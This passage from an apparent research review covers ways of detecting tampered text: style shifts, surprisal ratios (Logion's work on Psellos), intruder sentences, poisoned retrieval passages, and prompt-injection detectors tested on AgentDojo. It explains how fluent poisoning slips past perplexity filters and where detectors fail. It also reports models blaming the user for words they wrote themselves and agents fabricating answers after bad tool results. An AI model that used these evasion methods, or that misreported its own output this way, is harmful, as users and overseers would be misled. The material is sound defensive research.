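PAN's documents combine text by several writers, whereas a tampered document is usually one person's text with a small change. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing for such a change. One model wrote a story, and another model, or sometimes the same one, modified part of it. The first model then had to identify the changed portion. The study used six leading models and 36,000 stories.

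The models consistently did better than chance, but their accuracy varied a lot depending on which model had made the edits and which was looking for them. Some models' edits were far easier to find than others', which Zhu and colleagues attribute to some models having more distinctive styles. One model could also be good at finding a second model's edits even when the second was poor at finding the first's.

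This asymmetry makes sense if how much a sentence stands out depends on how varied the surrounding text is. A long, ornate sentence is conspicuous in a story of short, plain ones, but a short, plain sentence is much less conspicuous in a story that mixes long and short. The same inserted words could therefore be obvious in one document but not in another.

Accuracy fell as the stories got longer, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find. This may be partly because an edit at the very start has no earlier text to differ from.

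Zhu and colleagues measured how well a model could locate the changed portion of a story when it had been alerted that there was one. This is easier than judging, without an alert, whether a document has been changed at all. The model had also written the rest of the story, which may have given it an advantage it would lack with a stranger's contract. And changing part of a story can disturb its plot as well as its style, so some of the successes may have come from detecting an event that no longer made sense.

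Researchers have also prompted models to consider style as a clue to prefilled text. For example, the prompt in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) asks about "an abrupt style change" in the model's reply.

### Why a change of style proves little

Short passages contain few clues about who wrote them. If two people each write only "Thanks", a detector has no difference in style to find. Half the sentences in PAN's 2025 data have 15 words or fewer, according to Schmidt and colleagues. Some have only one or two words, and hundreds contain only punctuation marks.

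Reading more of the surrounding text helps slightly. When Sung and colleagues gave their Mistral system several sentences on either side of each gap, its score at the 2026 medium level rose from 0.682 to 0.707. But this works best when both authors have written several sentences in a row. If someone inserts a single sentence, most of the extra text on both sides of the gap comes from the original author.

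Many changes, such as a single altered digit, are too small to affect style. The task in PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) excludes such changes by design, because a single author writes each sentence in full. Its scores also don't measure whether a system can detect deletions.

A detector can also correctly find a change of author where nobody has tampered with the text. Companies assemble contracts from templates, colleagues write different sections of the same report, and journalists quote other people. Suppose a contract of 200 sentences contains five clauses that the other side's lawyers openly added and one that somebody secretly inserted. If the six clauses are in separate places in the middle of the contract, a perfect detector will mark 12 boundaries, and only two of them will surround the tampered clause. If the detector also wrongly marks 5% of the other 187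 gaps between sentences, it will add about nine more boundaries to check.

For the 2025 competition, Zangerle and colleagues removed quotations, one of these innocent causes, from the Reddit posts before mixing the posts. A detector that did well there could still flag every quotation in a news article as tampering.

One author's style varies too. A scientist may write a dry methods section and a lively introduction, and someone who drafts a report over several months may change writing habits. A user could ask a model to infer the author's usual style from the rest of the document, but that risks the circular reasoning that misled Horace's editors, particularly if the document contains more than one insertion.

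Style is stronger evidence when it shows more than that a second person wrote part of the text. Valla, for example, linked the Latin in the Donation of Constantine to a later period. A detector that reports only a large distance between two sentences doesn't give its user a specific claim like this to check.

A forger can also avoid a break in style by asking a language model to rewrite the new passage in the style of the old one. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score for period style suggests that current models are good at this. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that existing datasets don't cover authors who are trying to write cohesively with smooth transitions, which is what a forger would do.

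The closest measurements of how imitation affects detection use whole texts. In a separate 2026 competition, described in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), entrants had to decide whether a person or a machine had written a text, and the organisers had told the machines to imitate a specific human author. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.891 for a system that had reached 0.979 on the previous year's texts. Imitation may account for some of that drop, but the organisers had also promised new models and unfamiliar ways of disguising text. Condrey's system came seventh, and the runner-up averaged 0.974 over five measures, so a good detector could still recognise most of the imitations.

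Those detectors, though, had an entire text to work with and had trained on many examples of machine writing. A forger may need to disguise only one sentence, and can imitate the style of the rest of the document. No one has yet measured how often language models detect a passage rewritten to match the text around it.

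## Words the model did not expect

A language model predicts text by giving every possible next word a probability at each position. It can therefore score a document word by word, whereas a style detector compares whole sentences. If somebody alters a word, the model may give the new one a very low probability.

### Surprisal and perplexity

Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal,

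−ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave the word. The natural logarithm makes the unit a "nat". A word with a probability of 0.2 has a surprisal of 1.6 nats, and a word with a probability of 0.0005 has a surprisal of 7.6.

The usual score for a whole passage is its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal. For a passage of just those two words, the average would be 4.6 nats and the perplexity would be 100, meaning that the model would have been as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

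Averaging makes small changes hard to see. If a passage has 100 words and the model assigns each a probability of 0.2, the passage's perplexity is 5. Replacing one of them with a word of probability 0.0005 raises the perplexity only to 5.3.

Even the score of a single word can mislead, because most language models predict each word only from the words before it. Suppose somebody changes "She put the lettuce in the salad" to "She put the letter in the salad". The word "letter" is plausible after "She put the". The unexpected word is "salad", which was in the original sentence.

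Genuine words can also be very surprising. For example, a lease might name the landlord as Mrs Thistlewood, and someone might change the courts that hear disputes from those of England to those of Panama. A model might give both "Thistlewood" and "Panama" a probability of 0.0005, so both would score 7.6 nats. It could not have predicted the surname, because thousands were possible.

One way to separate tampered words from merely unusual ones is to compare each word's probability with that of the most likely word in its place. After "Mrs", the most likely word might be "Smith", with a probability of 0.01, which is 20 times that of "Thistlewood". After "the courts of", it might be "England", with a probability of 0.6, which is 1,200 times that of "Panama". The second ratio is far more suspicious, although the parties may really have chosen Panama.

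### How Logion finds copying errors

Logion, a project based at Princeton University, uses a ratio of this kind to find mistakes in Greek texts (Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues, *Logion*, 2023). The researchers first trained a language model called BERT on about 70 million words of premodern Greek. Training hides 15% of the text, and BERT learns to predict the missing pieces from the words on both sides. The researchers then trained it further on the works of Michael Psellos, an eleventh-century Byzantine author whose text they wanted to correct.

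To check a word, the program hides it and looks at the probabilities the model gives to the words that could fill the gap. It then calculates

*ρ* = *p*(transmitted word | context) / max *p*(*w* | context),

where the maximum covers only words *w* that differ from the transmitted word by at most a few letters. This limit keeps the search to words that a scribe could plausibly have miscopied. The count of letters also makes allowance for Greek vowels that came to sound alike, since scribes often confused them. A ratio of 1 means that no similar word fits better. The program ranks the words by this ratio and sends those with the lowest values to a philologist, who has to judge each suggestion like any other conjecture.

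*Artificial Intelligence and Greek Philology*, a volume edited by Battezzato, Graziosi and Haubold (2025), gives an English example. In "The quick brown fox bumps over the lazy dog", a model might give "bumps" a probability of 0.2% and "jumps" 20%. The ratio is then 0.01. (Later publications from the project turn the fraction upside down, so that this example scores 100 and high values are suspicious.)

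The ratio is a sensible choice because the word with the lowest ratio is the one where a small correction would make the sentence most probable. A sentence's probability is the probability of one word given the others, multiplied by the probability of the others. If only that word changes, the second factor stays the same, so it cancels from the ratio of the sentence's probabilities before and after the change. The argument assumes that all the model's predictions come from one consistent distribution over sentences, and Cowen-Breen and colleagues note that nobody seems to have proved this for BERT.

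The researchers tested the method by changing one random letter in each of 615 paragraphs, which averaged 230 words. Each change had to produce a word that Psellos used at least ten times, so a spelling checker would have missed it. The altered word had the lowest ratio in its paragraph about 90% of the time. When the researchers ranked words by probability alone, the altered word came first only 59.7% of the time, because some rare but genuine words had even lower probabilities.

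The method also found real mistakes. In one of Psellos's histories, a man who has been king twice prays for a third and a fourth term. The printed edition then has the words "And for indeed, he said, sun after clouds", which make little sense. Logion flagged *de*, part of the phrase *ē de*, and suggested joining the two words into one. Its top replacement, with a probability of 1.3%, was wrong, but its third, at 0.05%, was *hēdu*, "sweet", which makes the man say that sun after clouds is sweet. The researchers checked the manuscript and found that it has *hēdu*, which the modern editor had misread.

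A flag can be useful even if it points at the wrong word. In Psellos's commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, the printed text has "a limb" moving into whiteness. Logion flagged the small word next to "limb" and proposed a replacement that did not help. But when philologists followed up the flag, they found that the manuscripts have "something black" instead, which makes sense.

### Five hundred flags

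For the 2025 volume, Yuecheng Li and Johannes Haubold examined the first 500 flags in one of Logion's reports on Psellos. They considered only suggestions that changed a single letter.

| Verdict | First 50 flags | All 500 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, good correction | 34 | 91 |
| Real error, bad correction | 2 | 15 |
| Plausible or uncertain | 5 | 101 |
| Nothing wrong with the text | 6 | 278 |
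| Stray marks in the data | 3 | 15 |

Of the first 50 flags, 36 marked real errors, but most of these errors were modern. The first flag marked a word that doesn't exist, the result of a missing letter in the Greek for "the art of making statues". Li and Haubold describe the top flags as a more accurate kind of spell check.

Mistakes by medieval scribes are closer to tampering than typing errors are, because someone changed the text and the result usually still makes sense. Logion found and corrected 23 of these mistakes, but only two were among the first 50 flags. The ranking therefore brought typing errors to the top, but few scribal errors.

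Logion's false alarms tended to involve forms that are rare in Greek, such as the vocative, the optative and the future tense, which it suggested replacing with common ones. Textual critics, by contrast, traditionally tend to prefer the more difficult of two possible readings, because scribes were more likely to simplify a text than to complicate it. Cowen-Breen and colleagues acknowledge that a scribe's change can make a sentence more probable. A search for improbable words would then miss the scribe's simplification and flag the author's unusual wording elsewhere.

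### A test on real errors

Random letter changes poorly imitate scribes' mistakes, so Brooks, Haubold and colleagues built a test from real errors in *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (2024). They took 1,000 words from Psellos that Logion's ratio had marked as suspicious. Haubold spent more than 100 hours checking them against editions and manuscripts and reached a firm verdict on 763. Of these, 217 were errors: 114 from printed editions, 61 from scribes and 42 from digitisation. The researchers added 237 randomly chosen words, which they assumed were correct.

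The best detector used ELECTRA, a model whose training resembles looking for tampering. One network replaces some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network, which the researchers kept, learns to identify the replacements. The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5. ELECTRA scored 0.75 on digitisation errors, 0.71 on errors in printed editions, and only 0.59 on scribal errors. The best BERT detector scored 0.65, 0.67 and 0.57 respectively.

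General-purpose chatbots were almost useless for this task at the time. GPT-3.5 scored 0.51 and GPT-4 scored 0.57. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled a correct word as definitely wrong, with an explanation that broke basic rules of Greek grammar. Both models are long out of date, and a current one would probably do much better, but there seem to be no published results for newer models on this dataset.

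Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is circular, because it contains only errors that Logion's ratio had already picked out. It therefore cannot show how many errors the ratio misses, or how well another detector finds errors of a different kind.

### Text the model has already read

Logion's developers avoided training a model on the text it would check, because the model might have memorised the errors and come to expect them. For the 2025 reports, they split Psellos's works into five parts and checked each part with a model trained on the other four.

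The same problem affects any famous text. A model will assign low surprisal to the disputed verses in 1 Corinthians 14 whether or not Paul wrote them, because its training data contains many copies of the New Testament.

To avoid this problem, Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, trained ten versions of a model of Ancient Greek and withheld a different part of the literature from each, so that for any passage in their collection, at least one version was not trained on it. They also deleted sentences elsewhere that shared runs of five words with the withheld texts, because later authors quote earlier ones. They point out that a model may still have been trained on a commentary on the passage or a paraphrase of it.

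Stoicheia has so far been used to fill gaps in damaged texts, and has not been tested on finding errors. On gaps of one to ten characters in Greek inscriptions, its first answer was exactly right 74.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for Ithaca, a system from 2022. In training, Stoicheia also had to correct letters that software had replaced with wrong ones without marking them. This is close to error detection, so Stoicheia would be a natural model to try on the 2024 dataset.

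### A sentence from another document

Inserted passages are often whole sentences, and a sentence can be ordinary in itself but wrong for its surroundings. *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling* (Shen, Mistica and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models could find such a sentence. Its dataset, INSteD, has more than 170,000 texts of three to eight sentences, taken from the openings of Wikipedia articles and CNN news stories. In nearly half of them, the researchers replaced one sentence with one from another text on a similar subject. In a biography of an Irish handball player, for instance, the second sentence reads "It is a twelve time Asian Champion".

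The evidence that a sentence doesn't belong comes from its context. A model shown each sentence on its own did no better than it would have by always answering that the sentence belonged.

They trained several models on examples from one source and tested them on both. The table shows the results for ALBERT-xxLarge, the best of them. The second column gives the share of texts it correctly classified as having an intruder sentence or not, and the third gives its F1 for finding that sentence.

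| Training and test material | Correct verdicts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on news, tested on news | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| Trained on Wikipedia, tested on news | 89.1% | 86.7% |
| Trained on Wikipedia, tested on Wikipedia | 81.7% | 71.5% |
| Trained on news, tested on Wikipedia | 66.6% | 33.2% |

The last result is weak, since a program that never reported an intruder would have been right on 57.3% of the Wikipedia texts. Other models' accuracy fell even more on unfamiliar material. BERT-Large's accuracy on news fell from 82.4% to 61.5% when its training examples came from Wikipedia. If the models had learned what makes texts coherent in general, their accuracy should have fallen much less. Someone who trains a detector on news stories and uses it on contracts should expect a similar drop.

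Readers could not detect some of the intruder sentences from the text alone. In a sample of 100 altered Wikipedia texts, 27 were wrong only in their facts, such as one in which a sentence gave a building the address of a different one. This helps explain why paid workers, whom the researchers had told not to check facts, judged only 66.6% of the Wikipedia texts correctly.

ALBERT did better than people partly on texts of this kind. It got 181 altered texts right that all five workers who read them got wrong, and 97% of these needed fact-checking. ALBERT's original training included Wikipedia, so it may have memorized the genuine articles. If so, it was using what a textual critic would call another copy of the text, and it would have no such copy of a private document.

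The 2021 study used models far smaller than current ones, so its scores are useful mainly for the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar material.

### Perplexity filters

Systems that answer questions from retrieved passages can use surprisal to try to filter out passages that an attacker has planted in the collection they search. The simplest filter calculates the perplexity of each passage with a small language model and discards any passage above a threshold before the answering model reads it. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), for example, does this with GPT-2.

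Checking for unexpected words works well against one kind of attack, in which a program tries out tokens until the passage has the effect the attacker wants. The result is often gibberish. In *MIRAGE* (2025), passages from one such program had a median log-perplexity (average surprisal) of nearly 5, compared with about 1 for ordinary documents, so a simple threshold could separate them.

The paper's own attack produces fluent passages, and their median was also about 1. This is expected of text written by a language model, because the model picks words that it assigns high probability to, and other models trained on similar text tend to assign high probability to the same words.

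Fluent planted passages can look less suspicious than genuine ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured how well perplexity separated planted from genuine passages in three collections. The AUROC was 0.548 on one collection of general questions, barely better than guessing, and 0.760 on another. On financial texts it was 0.197, meaning the genuine passage had the higher perplexity about 80% of the time. Perplexity there averaged 11.4 for planted passages and 20.1 for genuine ones. A filter that instead discarded the most predictable passages would have caught many of the attacks but also removed the clearest genuine texts.

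An attacker can also alter a genuine document instead of writing a new one. *Someone Hid It* (2026) found that such changes raised the perplexity of every attacked document. But none of the altered documents exceeded the highest perplexity already present in collections of about 50,000 documents, and most did not rank among the 100 highest. A filter given only the altered version cannot detect the increase because it has no original for comparison.

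*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes a filter that splits a passage into two chunks and measures the difference between their perplexities. A technical document might be hard to predict throughout, but a clumsy insertion would make one chunk much harder to predict than the other. The filter flags a passage if the difference is larger than it is for nearly all of the passages in a clean set.

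This method suits insertions better than a single threshold for every document, but it still produces false alarms. If the cutoff is the 95th percentile of the clean passages, the filter will flag about 5% of untouched passages. If attacks are rare, these false alarms will far outnumber the planted passages. The method can also miss a fluent insertion, which may not make either chunk harder to predict.

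### When someone swaps a word as the model writes

All these methods use a program to read the model's probabilities. They don't test whether the model itself will mention a word it gave a low probability. In August 2026, Cetoli measured both the probabilities and the mentions with the Sleight of Word benchmark, which replaces "the" with an unrelated word as a model writes.

The experiment covered 19 open models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each answered 100 simple factual questions 101 times, with a different substitute for "the" each time. After every swap, Cetoli recorded the average surprisal of the next eight tokens and compared it with the average for the same model's untouched answer. Cetoli excluded the inserted word because the model hadn't chosen it. Three of the tested models then labelled all the answers by majority vote.

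Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. At the top of that range, the perplexity of the following text was about 1.7 times as high as normal. The models' written output varied much more.

| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Remarked on an odd word | Still gave the right answer | Became incoherent or fixated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 48% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 14% | 32% | 82% |
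| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 12% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.10 | 9% | 47% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 28% | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 1% | 48% | 62% |

The share of answers that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% to 46% across the models. Fewer than 0.1% of answers said that a word had been replaced, and the share was no higher than 1.3% for any model. Even these figures may be too high. One of the answers counted listed "Hammock" among the days of the week, called it a typo, and said that it should be replaced with Sunday, but didn't say that anyone had changed the word.

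The rise in a model's surprisal had little relation to how often the model remarked on it. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.2 across the 19 models. The model's family mattered more. The five models that remarked most often all belong to the Qwen2.5 family or derive from it.

When a model commented on an inserted word, it usually gave an innocent explanation. After software put "rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B wrote, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word "doormat" to the user, though it appeared only in the model's own answer.

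High surprisal shows that a word did not fit, but a slip or a joke would have the same effect as tampering. In most of the text that models learn from, an odd word in someone's reply is that person's own mistake, so a model with no information about the software might reasonably explain the word that way. The low rate of explicit reports therefore doesn't prove that the models lacked the evidence to suspect a swap, since nobody asked them about one.

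The rise in surprisal is also weaker evidence than it appears. Cetoli compared the eight tokens after each swap with the average for a whole clean answer, not with the same eight positions. The token after "the" is often a noun, which is harder to predict than most tokens, so some rise might have occurred even without a swap. The swaps also sent the answers in new directions, and a rambling answer may be harder to predict for reasons that have little to do with the inserted word. Cetoli notes that a more thorough test would continue the untouched answer from the point of each swap and compare the two versions.

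The tampering was also far more extensive than a forger's would be. The software replaced nearly every "the", so when a model tried to explain the problem, the software often corrupted the explanation too. Most answers broke down, whereas a forger would make one change and leave the rest readable. All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, some in compressed form, and larger models may well respond differently. The models that can reason at length may not have done so under the standard prompt.

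A developer who runs an open model can read its surprisal even if the model's output doesn't mention anything unusual. Cetoli's averages do not show how well this would detect tampering, because an average rise over thousands of trials may be too small to identify a single altered answer.

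## False claims and planted instructions in search results and tool outputs

A model that searches for information usually receives passages by several authors. It can compare them, which isn't possible with a single document, but almost anyone may have written or altered them.

Many AI systems answer questions this way, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A developer splits a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals or a set of web pages, into short passages. Software computes an embedding for each passage, the same kind of list of numbers that style detectors use. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question, finds the few passages with the most similar embeddings, and puts them in the prompt. The model writes its answer from those passages.

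An attacker can edit a page before the software stores it, add false passages to the collection (which researchers call corpus poisoning), or change the results on their way to the model. Search offers little protection, because it selects passages for their relevance, and a false passage on the right subject is as relevant as a true one. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which planting five passages per question in a collection of millions made attacks succeed about 90% of the time. The paper adds that the usual quality scores can miss these attacks. Those scores measure whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved passages, which an answer copied from a planted passage would be.

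### Comparing sources

A user might ask when a bridge opened and get four passages from the search. A checker extracts and pairs their claims as it would within a single document, but it also has to make sure that the passages don't describe two bridges with the same name. It then weighs how well the passages agree. If three give 1931 and one gives 1913, the mistake is more likely to be 1913.

Giri and colleagues used a small model that other researchers had trained to detect contradictions between two texts. It gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 to real contradictions, but also to pairs of unrelated texts. They therefore didn't count a high score against a model's answer, because doing so would have penalised harmless passages that were off topic.

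A checker also has to keep searching after it finds support for a claim. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the French title Duke of Châtellerault. A table in one Wikipedia article gave 1492 as the year the title was created. An ordinary fact-checking program could find that table, mark the date as supported and stop. But the text of the same article gave 1515, and another article showed that 1492 was the year the first duke was born.

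In their definition, a fact *f* from a collection *C* is inconsistent if

some set of documents *E* ⊆ *C* refutes *f*.

One refutation is enough to prove a fact inconsistent, whereas proving it consistent would mean going through the whole collection.

### Contradictions across Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system that looks for such conflicts. It takes one fact, searches Wikipedia for related passages, checks whether any of them contradict the fact, and uses the results to choose the next search. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ, or ask a language model to explain a technical term. Finally, it gives the fact a score between 0 and 1 and shows the evidence to a person.

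The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23, a precision of 52%. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia contradict another, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The true share could be higher, because CLAIRE may have missed some conflicts.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors then tested CLAIRE. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another without it, where they could use search engines and chatbots instead. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. The group was small, though, and the researchers had picked articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so editors might gain less on a typical page.

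CLAIRE is much weaker without a person to review its findings. The researchers measured this with WikiCollide, a set they built of 955 Wikipedia facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent after seeing CLAIRE's evidence. On the half reserved for testing, CLAIRE running on GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.751 and classified 69.3% of the facts correctly, compared with 59% for calling every fact consistent. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o. WikiCollide can't be used to measure how many contradictions CLAIRE never finds, because CLAIRE supplied much of the evidence for the labels.

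Many of CLAIRE's errors came from misreading the context. It mixed up people who shared a name, and it flagged harmless rounding and pairs of statements that were true at different times. It also treated the Japanese album title "DoriMusu 1" as conflicting with its English version, "Dreams 1".

Numbers accounted for 54.7% of the inconsistencies in WikiCollide, and 42% of those numbers were off by one, often in a year. The researchers' estimate implies at least 37 million inconsistent facts across Wikipedia, so a conflict between two articles is a good reason to look up the original source but very weak evidence of tampering.

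### Why copies are not separate witnesses

Agreement between sources is only reassuring if they got their information independently. Suppose each of three websites has a 10% chance of giving the wrong year for the bridge. If they made their mistakes independently, the chance that all three are wrong would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If the second and third websites copied the first, the chance is still 10%, and a reader who has seen one of them learns nothing from the other two. For the same reason, textual critics count manuscripts with shared errors as a single witness.

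Someone who poisons a collection can produce this false agreement deliberately. If one person planted all five passages that a search returns, the passages will agree and a majority vote will select the false claim. Some models are also very sensitive to repetition, as the experiment with the invented country of Xaltruvia showed.

A checker could look for passages that share unusual wording or the same mistake and count them as one source. This would catch only the obvious copies, because passages with no words in common may still come from the same source. Ideally, the checker would find out where each passage got its information, but a passage often contains no clue about that.

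### Finding the poisoned passage

*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) gives the checking model three tasks: deciding whether a set of retrieved documents contains a contradiction, naming its type, and identifying the conflicting documents. Even a model that did all three perfectly would not have determined which document to distrust.

Giri and colleagues tried to automate that decision with a program that gives each answer a trust score,

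*T* = 0.4*F* + 0.35*C* + 0.25(1 − *P*).

*F* measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer, *C* how well they agree with each other, and *P* how likely it is that someone has poisoned them. To estimate *P*, the program looks for suspicious phrases, odd formatting, conflicts within or between passages, and passages that differ in subject from the others. It flags any answer with a score below 0.5.

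In this formula, *P* can lower the score by at most 0.25, so an answer could pass even when the program rated poisoning as almost certain. To prevent this, the researchers multiply the score by a factor that shrinks as *P* rises above 0.7. At *P* = 0.9 the factor is 0.733, which reduces a passing score of 0.59 to a failing 0.43.

They tested the program with Llama 3.3 70B on questions that invite common misconceptions. Each run had 15 poisoned items and 85 clean ones.

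| What the tampering did | Poisoned items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Added an instruction | 15 of 15 | 1 of 85 |
| Added a contradictory statement | 8 of 15 | 1 of 85 |
| Weakened or qualified a claim | 3 of 15 | 0 of 85 |
| Swapped a name or number | 0 of 15 | 0 of 85 |

The exact rates are uncertain because each run had only 15 poisoned items, but their order stayed the same across repeated runs. The low rates may also slightly understate how well the program detects poisoned passages, because an item counted as a miss even if the search had never returned the passage. An added instruction is easier to detect than a swapped name because it changes how the passage reads. A swapped name leaves an ordinary sentence that only someone who knows the facts would question.

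The program did worse in other tests. On a set of 40 rules for writing secure software, it caught 7 of 12 swaps, probably because a changed identifier clashed with other rules. But it also flagged 17 of 68 clean items and missed all 12 added contradictions. On the original questions, with Qwen 3.5 35B in place of Llama, it flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean items. Qwen tended to open with cautious phrases such as "Based on the provided context", which made its answers look less well supported.

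A classifier that reads only the text does little better against subtle changes. *RAGuard* (2026) tested one on equal numbers of genuine and poisoned passages about general-knowledge questions. It caught about 23% of the poisoned passages, and 85% of the passages it flagged were poisoned. These figures imply that it also flagged about 4% of the genuine passages. At the same error rates, if only one passage in 50 were poisoned, only about 10% of its flags would be correct.

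*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) instead examines which tokens influenced the model's answer. With the small open model Phi-4-mini, this method detected more than 90% of attacks, with a false positive rate of just over 10%. If one question in 50 involved an attack, about one flag in six would be correct. The method is therefore useful for choosing which answers a person should review, but too imprecise for blocking answers automatically.

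### A stray sentence in a relevant passage

Poisoned passages can also be mostly genuine. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, took passages that answered a search query, inserted a random sentence from elsewhere, and asked models to rate the result for relevance from 0 to 3. GPT-4o gave the top score to 53.2% of passages that began with a random sentence, although the instructions reserved that score for passages "dedicated to the query". (It gave at least 2 to 97.9% of them, but the instructions allowed some extraneous material at that level, so this was not necessarily an error.)

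GPT-4o was not warned about tampering in this test. When Tamber and Lin added an instruction not to give the top score to passages with unrelated content, the share of such passages that received it fell from about 42% to about 10%, averaged over several ways of inserting the sentences. GPT-4o could therefore recognise most of the stray sentences but had not treated them as important. The new instruction also moved GPT-4o's ratings further from those of human judges. The model dates from August 2024, and current models may need less prompting.

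Tamber and Lin also trained a classifier on passages with random sentences inserted. It missed fewer than 1% of the insertions in web passages like those it had trained on, and 8.9% in research papers about COVID-19. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of the untouched web passages. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 106,000 of the 8.8 million passages in the collection. A second classifier, trained on hateful insertions, missed about a quarter of the ordinary insertions. It also flagged 12.6% of genuine posts from a finance collection, perhaps because they often contain coarse language.

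Like perplexity filters, these classifiers can't be expected to catch a fluent false statement on the right subject.

### Text that gives orders

Prompt injection should be easier to detect than a false claim, because a detector only has to recognize instructions to the model and doesn't need factual knowledge.

A detector usually reads a document or tool output before the main model does. It may be a small classifier that scores the text and flags it above some threshold, or a language model prompted to look for planted instructions. Some detectors also mark where the planted text begins and ends, so that a program can remove it instead of discarding the whole document.

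Planted instructions are hard to detect because honest documents are also full of instructions. Manuals contain operating steps, and someone may email the user to ask for a report by Friday. If the user has asked an AI agent to deal with the day's email, they may want it to send the report. The detector therefore has to judge whom an instruction addresses and whether following it would serve the user's request, often without seeing that request.

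*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, tested how well language models flag and locate planted text. The table shows the range of results across three groups of attacks.

| Model | Attacked documents flagged | Planted text located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.9–100% | 95.5–98.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 97.9–99.8% | 92.1–96.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.8–97.0% | 63.8–74.5% |

None of the models flagged a benign document. The two best missed very little, and both are open models that a company could run itself. GPT-OSS-20B often detected that a document contained planted text but could not mark it correctly. A location counted as correct if the predicted beginning and end were each more than 50% similar to the real ones, so a program that cut at those points might leave a few planted words behind or remove some genuine ones. The attacks came from 20 templates, which is much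 less variety than a detector would meet in use.

Other detectors raise far more false alarms, particularly on tool outputs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo, a common test environment for agents. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. It has more than 900 combinations of a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, and a planted instruction that conflicts with it. Programs then check what the agent did, for instance whether it transferred any money.

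*Passing the Test You Trained On* ran detectors on AgentDojo outputs that contained no attack. Horizon-Labs flagged none of them and Wolf Defender 0.9%, but PIGuard flagged 29.5% and ProtectAI v2 30.1%. ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The figure for tasks is so much higher because an agent reads several outputs in the course of a task, and one alarm is enough to stop it. With a 30% chance of an alarm at each output, a task with three outputs would have a

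1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

chance of at least one, if the alarms were independent.

The same detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 66.9% of tool outputs on τ-bench, another set of agent tasks, whose tools return structured data. A developer who had tested it only on ordinary prose would have expected very few false alarms. In a typical false alarm, it flagged a message confirming a password.

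A low false positive rate does not by itself show that a detector works, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have a rate of zero. The detector of hijacked agents described earlier would miss one attack in five even at the threshold where most of its alerts were false. Detectors generally catch even fewer attacks when attackers adapt to them.

### Tool results that are false but contain no orders

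If someone changes a figure in a database, an agent that queries it receives a false result that contains no instruction for a detector to find. *RITE* (2026) calls this a silent error, meaning a result that is wrong in a way that matters to the task but is plausible, has the right format and comes with no error message. A faulty tool can also cause a silent error, and the agent sees the same thing in either case. Several studies from autumn 2026 have measured whether agents notice these errors.

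In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) used software to intercept the tools of agents that were booking travel, trading shares or managing files. In some runs, the software falsified one result by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. The prompt included an instruction to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly, but didn't mention the experiment.

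Agents treated the falsified result as a problem in 58.8% of runs. They also treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of runs in which nothing was wrong, so their balanced accuracy was 66%. When a tool returned an explicit error message instead, they reacted to it 91.3% of the time. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to error messages more than to the content of a result.

The agents could catch some false values by comparing them with what they already knew, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold or a list that had lost an item since the last query, but a changed share price might not conflict with anything they knew. Adding a line to the prompt that asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result did not improve their detection rate, which was 60.6% without the line and 59.6% with it. The study's six models, from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, were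 not the strongest available, and larger ones may do better.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps. Kraishan found that models with extended reasoning noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without it. But Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that removing the chain of thought made confident wrong answers 8.3 points more common. Kraishan recorded whether the agent reacted to the result as a problem, while Kaynar and colleagues recorded whether its final answer was false. These measures can differ because an agent may avoid being misled by a bad result without remarking on it.

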